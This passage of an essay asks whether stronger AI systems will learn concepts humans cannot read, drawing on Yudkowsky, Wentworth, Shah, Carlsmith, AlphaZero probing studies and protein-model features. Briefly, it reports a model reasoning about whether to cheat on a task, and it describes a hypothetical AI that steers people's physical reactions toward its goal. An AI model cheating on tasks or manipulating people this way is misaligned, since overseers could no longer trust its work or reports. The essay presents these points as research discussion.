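*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the University of Chicago's existential-risk site, more usefully divides concepts into perceptual and theoretical. Perceptual concepts pick out ordinary things and their visible properties, such as dogs, tables and roundness. Our idea of a dog has changed little since ancient Greece, and the essay's author doubts that a very advanced system would find a better way of recognising dogs than by the features people use. The author therefore expects no final fall for these concepts. People keep replacing their theoretical concepts, however. Fundamental physics has changed completely since ancient Greece, and a stronger system would probably change it again.

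The essay's last group consists of concepts people invent for a particular activity, such as the pawn in chess. Nobody would think of a piece of wood as a pawn if chess didn't exist. An AI system working in areas that people have never organised into concepts could invent many such concepts that people have had no reason to think of.

This division makes the curve less useful as a single forecast for all concepts. A successor's representation of a kitchen could stay readable even if its representation of a new material was unreadable. Safety researchers would then need to know which kind of concept the model uses for the decisions they worry about.

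### The case for alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, wrote in a 2022 list of dangers that an AI "does not think like you do" and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He expected its thoughts to be incomprehensible even to someone who could see past the numbers that encode them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) considers this the main source of their disagreement. He thinks that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and that he himself would be similarly pessimistic if he rejected it too. He gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being right about this.

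In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth illustrates the alien case with an AI that models the whole world directly in terms of quantum fields, the basic quantities of particle physics. It could predict what a person will say because its simulation would include the person's body in full detail, but it would never need a variable for "person", "promise" or "word". To express an instruction in the system's own terms, someone would have to specify it at the level of quantum fields.

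Another participant objected that such a capable system could use human concepts to answer questions, just as a trained physicist can solve a school mechanics problem without relativity. Wentworth replied that it wouldn't need to, because it could simulate what would happen after each sound its loudspeaker might make, then produce the sounds that led to its goal. On an exam, it might do better by predicting how the examiner would physically react than by thinking about what the questions meant.

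Wentworth does not expect real systems to work like this. The example is unrealistic because a system with limited memory and time cannot track every particle and has to use summaries. The thought experiment still shows that high ability and fluent conversation don't strictly require human concepts. To show that alien concepts are likely in practice, one must also argue that the summaries a strong system needs are unlike ours.

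*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons to think AGI will learn concepts unlike ours. There may be many equally good ways to divide up the world, and human needs and brains may determine which ones people use. Some concepts may be more useful than ours, especially for difficult scientific problems. Or the true structure of the world may be very different from the picture our concepts give, in which case a system that models the world better will move further away from our concepts.

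The first and last of these reasons have opposite implications for convergence. If the world permits many equally good sets of concepts, strong systems could differ from one another as well as from people. But if the world's true structure is alien to us, strong systems should become more alike as they approach it, and harder for people to read. In that case, the hopeful argument would fail even if Huh and colleagues are right that networks are converging on a shared model of reality.

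Yudkowsky's comment on Wentworth's essay is more moderate than the line from his list. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons belong to the part of its model that only has to predict the natural world. He expects less agreement between people and AIs on concepts about possible actions, and the least on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. One of his examples is "easy to understand", which people judge partly by effort. An AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort, and could instead sort problems by which of several methods will solve them. Yudkowsky considers human values and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

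If he is right, the most encouraging findings about readable features may be weak evidence about whether models share our idea of being helpful. Those findings involve features for things like DNA, French and curved edges, which depend little on the nature of the system that has them. Every model could have these features without sharing that idea.

Other participants pointed out that an AI has to predict people as well as electrons. A system that forecasts what people will do could benefit from a compact description of what they want, including the values they profess but don't live up to. It might represent human values clearly without sharing them. This would help interpretability researchers, who could look for the representation, but finding it would not show whether the system uses it to choose its own actions.

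### The case against alien concepts

Shah accepts that sufficiently intelligent systems will probably find better concepts that are alien to us, but in 2020 he expected systems only moderately more intelligent than people to keep using concepts people could understand. He reasoned that people lack better concepts mainly because they lack the data, computing power or other resources needed to find them, and that a system not far above human level should face similar limits.

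This view was part of Shah's broader optimism about AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, he gave an "extremely rough" 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most concerned about the far future. His main reason was that he expected AI to develop gradually, so people could correct problems as they appeared. Gradual development fits well with the Olah curve, because readable systems somewhat above human level could help people prepare for the less readable ones after them. But the argument about resources is weaker for specialised systems, because a model can be unimpressive in general and still have learned from far more protein sequences or chess games than any person could study.

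Wentworth's argument depends on the concepts people can learn as well as those they already have. People from a culture that has never seen snow may have no concept of it, but they would recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they moved somewhere snowy. He expects most unfamiliar AI concepts to be like this, at least until systems have enough hardware to use concepts too large for a human brain. Entropy and inclusive genetic fitness support him to some extent, because they were useful for predicting the world long before anyone formulated them, and students now learn them from textbooks. Both sides can use such examples, though, because people would not know about useful concepts that no person can learn.

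The natural-latents theorem guarantees a translation between two agents' concepts only where the agents make the same predictions about the things in question. A stronger system is most likely to have concepts alien to people where it predicts better than they do, so the theorem does not settle whether people could read its representations.

Another argument against complete alienness is that an AI that could make no sense of human concepts could not learn from our books and equations. It would have to rediscover science through experiments, which take time however fast it thinks. If it does understand our science, it must represent our concepts somehow, and people could try to find those representations. But as in the quantum-field example, a system could in principle predict the contents of a physics book without using the book's concepts. A system that understands some human concepts also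 may not use them in its own reasoning.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, argues that under today's methods a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains it to act, so later training can build on representations of human ideas such as goodness. Natural selection, by contrast, produced people who lacked the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so that concept could not directly motivate them. He also cites the readable features that interpretability researchers have found, but notes that they are a selected sample.

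Carlsmith still finds it plausible that AI systems will have strange motivations. He cites an OpenAI model that repeatedly used odd phrases, such as "they parted illusions", in its written reasoning about whether to cheat on a task. But he argues that an alien system is not necessarily dangerous. It might behave strangely on some unusual inputs but not on the ones that matter, or its strange behaviour might not lead to catastrophe. If so, a successor may not need to be fully readable to be safe. People would still want a way to tell which inputs will cause the strange behaviour.

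The positions depend on different premises, so different evidence would count against each.

| Position | What it must assume | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts become alien | The best summaries for a stronger system are ones people cannot learn or translate | Systems that surpass people without human data still use concepts people have or can learn |
| Natural abstractions persist | The world favours the same summaries for people and for stronger systems, or at least ones that people can learn | Systems that surpass people depend on summaries that experts cannot learn even with help |
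| Human data keeps models human-like | Concepts from human text survive later training and remain in use | Those concepts fade as models learn from their own experience |

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero allows a test of the first two positions. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without seeing human games, and became stronger at all three than any person. Given a board position, its network returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then uses these to explore promising sequences of moves.

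McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) chose to study AlphaZero in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* because earlier discoveries of readable features had two possible explanations that would not extend to stronger systems. The earlier networks might have been readable because they learned from human data, or because they were relatively simple and did not exceed human performance. Neither explanation would account for human concepts in AlphaZero.

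The team took a wide range of concepts from existing chess programs, which compute them by explicit rules. The simplest include whether a side has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop from advancing). Others include mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and an overall evaluation of the position. For each concept, the team fitted sparse linear probes to every block of the network at many stages of training.

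The probes could reconstruct many of the concepts reliably, often more accurately from the network's activations than from the raw description of the board. The network therefore seems to have computed information that is hard to read directly from that description. Concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run, and many of them emerged at about the same early point, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win from sets of human concepts, to see which ones mattered for it. The value of the pieces on the board mattered most at first, and king safety and mobility became important much later.

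AlphaZero was never trained on chess books, yet its activations contained much of what they discuss. This is good evidence that human data does not explain all readable features. The most likely explanation is that these concepts help any player trying to win at chess. During training, AlphaZero's choice of opening moves developed in some ways as human players' choices did historically, and in other ways quite differently.

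It is less clear how far the result extends. People invented chess, and its rules define a small setting, with 64 squares and the same aim for every player. The concept of a passed pawn follows almost directly from those rules, whereas concepts such as fairness or honesty do not follow from anything so simple. The system's superhuman strength also depends on search as well as the network, so some of it may come from looking further ahead rather than from better concepts.

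The probes offer only detection, the first grade of readability, so they could not reveal a concept that players lack. McGrath and colleagues also note that they measured correlation, which does not show that AlphaZero uses a concept to choose its moves. The probes' reconstructions tended to be incomplete, so even where the network's knowledge was close to a human concept, it was not quite the same.

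### Looking for concepts absent from human play

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), including Kim, looked for concepts that such probes miss. They used Kim's circles, H for human concepts and M for machine concepts. They wanted to find concepts in M but outside H, and hoped to bring some of them into H by teaching them to people.

They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because the difference was likely to involve something the program had learned recently. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse sequences that it had also considered. If a concept explains the choice, it should be more strongly present along the preferred sequence. They therefore looked for a direction v that would

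minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …
subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ is the network's activation vector at a step of the preferred sequence and z⁻ is the vector at the same step of a worse one. Minimising the sum of absolute values favours directions that use few neurons. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

For example, suppose that z⁺ minus z⁻ is (2, 1, 0) at one step and (2, −1, 3) at the next, and that v must score the preferred sequence at least 1 higher at each step. Without a margin, a vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality. The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), because the first neuron alone separates the two sequences at both steps.

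The team tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. On new positions, the inequality held 99% of the time for concepts describing which pieces were on the board, 92% for a set of strategic themes and 76% for concepts from the chess program Stockfish, all measured in the same layer. Adding a strategic concept's direction to the activations could also make AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme, which suggests that at least some of the directions affect its play.

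The search produced many directions, but some represented familiar concepts and others fit only one position, so the researchers applied two filters.

The first filter was teachability. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same move as the final version on positions illustrating a concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. When they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead, it improved much less on the concept. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

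The second filter was novelty. The team recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from top human games, then found the main directions of variation in each set. They scored each concept v by how well those directions could reproduce it:

novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games)

If v is (3, 4), and the main direction is (1, 0) in human games and (0.6, 0.8) in AlphaZero's, the best approximation of v is (3, 0) using the human direction and (3, 4) using AlphaZero's. The squared errors are 16 and 0, so the novelty score is 16. The team kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions approximated it better than the human ones, no matter how many directions the team used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

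A concept counts as "novel" here if it is typical of AlphaZero's games rather than human ones. The test doesn't show that no person has ever thought of the concept, because both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network. The two sets were also quite similar overall. In one late layer, the activations spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%.

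### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, the highest rank in chess. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the best players in the world, and the fourth was rated between 2600 and 2700. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage.

The players first solved the puzzles without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

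| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The first three players had 12 puzzles per test and the fourth had 16, so these percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 afterwards. The individual gains were five, three, two and one puzzles.

The result is promising, but the experiment was small. The puzzles in the second test were different and may have been easier, and any strong player might improve after studying AlphaZero's analysis. Because all four grandmasters studied the selected concepts, it's unclear whether they learned those concepts or improved through general practice. It would help to have a comparison group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the student network did in the earlier test. But the scores may also understate what the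 players learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but decided against it.

One of the puzzles shows what a new concept could look like. The grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated it to the natural square. The advanced pawn left Black's king slightly weaker. In one line of play, this let White give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

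The grandmaster missed AlphaZero's idea in all four of the first puzzles for this concept but found it in two of the four new ones. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever.

Provoking a pawn and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but combining them seemed new, as did AlphaZero's readiness to play the combination against the usual principles. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players learn rules of thumb that influence which ideas they consider in a position, while AlphaZero learned without them. When the team mapped this concept's connections to known ones, the strongest were with gaining space and recapturing pieces. These concepts were unfamiliar but not alien in Yudkowsky's sense, because people could describe them in terms they already had.

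Another concept involved giving up material for more space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, though not all of the reasoning behind it, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle. The team concluded that the grandmaster had probably not learned the concept, and that teaching it might take more examples.

### Why teachable concepts are a selected sample

The study shows that a superhuman system can contain some useful ideas that experts do not normally apply but seem able to learn, but not what proportion of the system's ideas are like this. Of every 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the teachability filter and 175 would pass both filters, and the grandmasters saw only a few of those 175.

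The filter could have removed the other 9,825 candidates for several reasons. Many probably represented concepts people already have or described only one position, but others may have been real concepts that were difficult to teach. The filter doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the share that survived is weak evidence for or against readability.

The filter could have removed the most alien concepts. Suppose AlphaZero had 50 new concepts, of which 10 were easy to teach to the student network and 40 were so intricate that it made little progress on them. The researchers would show the grandmasters only the first 10. If the grandmasters learned eight, someone might conclude that people can learn 80% of the new concepts, when the true figure could be as low as 16%.

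The method could have missed some concepts before any filtering. It looks for concepts that the network represents as single directions, so it may overlook those represented as curves or in more complicated ways. It also looks only for concepts that distinguish a good plan from a worse one, so it might never find a fact that AlphaZero takes into account in every plan.

Teaching a network is also different from teaching a person. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same kind of internal representation, and training could adjust its weights directly. A grandmaster may be confused by a concept that the network learns easily, or may grasp from a sentence a concept that is hard for the network to learn from examples. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that what can be taught to a network may differ from what can be taught to a person.

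Finally, the grandmasters learned to choose certain moves, which doesn't quite meet any of the three grades of readability. A player can imitate a plan without being able to say what the corresponding direction encodes, and knowing a few plans falls far short of explaining AlphaZero's play. Filan had written in his review that Go players learned a great deal from watching strong programs, but he knew of no new Go knowledge that came from looking inside one. The chess study went further by using the network's activations to choose what to teach, though it still taught by showing experts good moves.

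Chess is also unusually well suited to this kind of work, because the search supplies worse plans to compare with the preferred one, and players can check a surprising move by working out the moves that follow. A successor's advice about medicine or policy might take years to check, and those fields might have no experts as advanced as the grandmasters were in chess.

### Features of protein models

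Researchers can ask the same question about protein language models, whose subject people did not invent. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, usually by predicting amino acids that researchers have hidden. People decide which proteins to sequence, but evolution produced the sequences, and nobody can read one the way they read a sentence.

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the protein model ESM-2. Some features matched properties that biologists had already recorded, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules. Others responded to consistent patterns but did not match anything in the existing records.

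The matches resemble McGrath and colleagues' findings in chess. A model that learned without written descriptions of proteins represents some properties that biologists had identified by other means. This supports the view that some concepts come from the subject itself. But many of these properties have direct physical consequences for a protein, so they are among the concepts any learner is most likely to find.

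The features without a match are harder to interpret. Suppose a feature is active in ten proteins, and biologists have recorded a zinc-binding site where it is active in eight of them. The other two may have the same site but lack the record. If so, the feature is readable and the database is incomplete. Another feature might be active in ten proteins that have no recorded property in common. It could represent an undiscovered biological property, an accident of how the sequences were collected, or an arbitrary division made by the autoencoder. Researchers can check the last possibility by training a second autoencoder, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for GPT-2. Deciding between the other two may take laboratory experiments.

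An unmatched feature may therefore still represent a concept people can understand. Biologists may be able to name it once they know what to look for, much as Othello researchers could read the board once they tried "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". But they would have to do new biology to find out, which is an example of the rising effort that Olah expected. When a model represents facts about a subject that people haven't discovered, reading its features can take as much work as discovering those facts.
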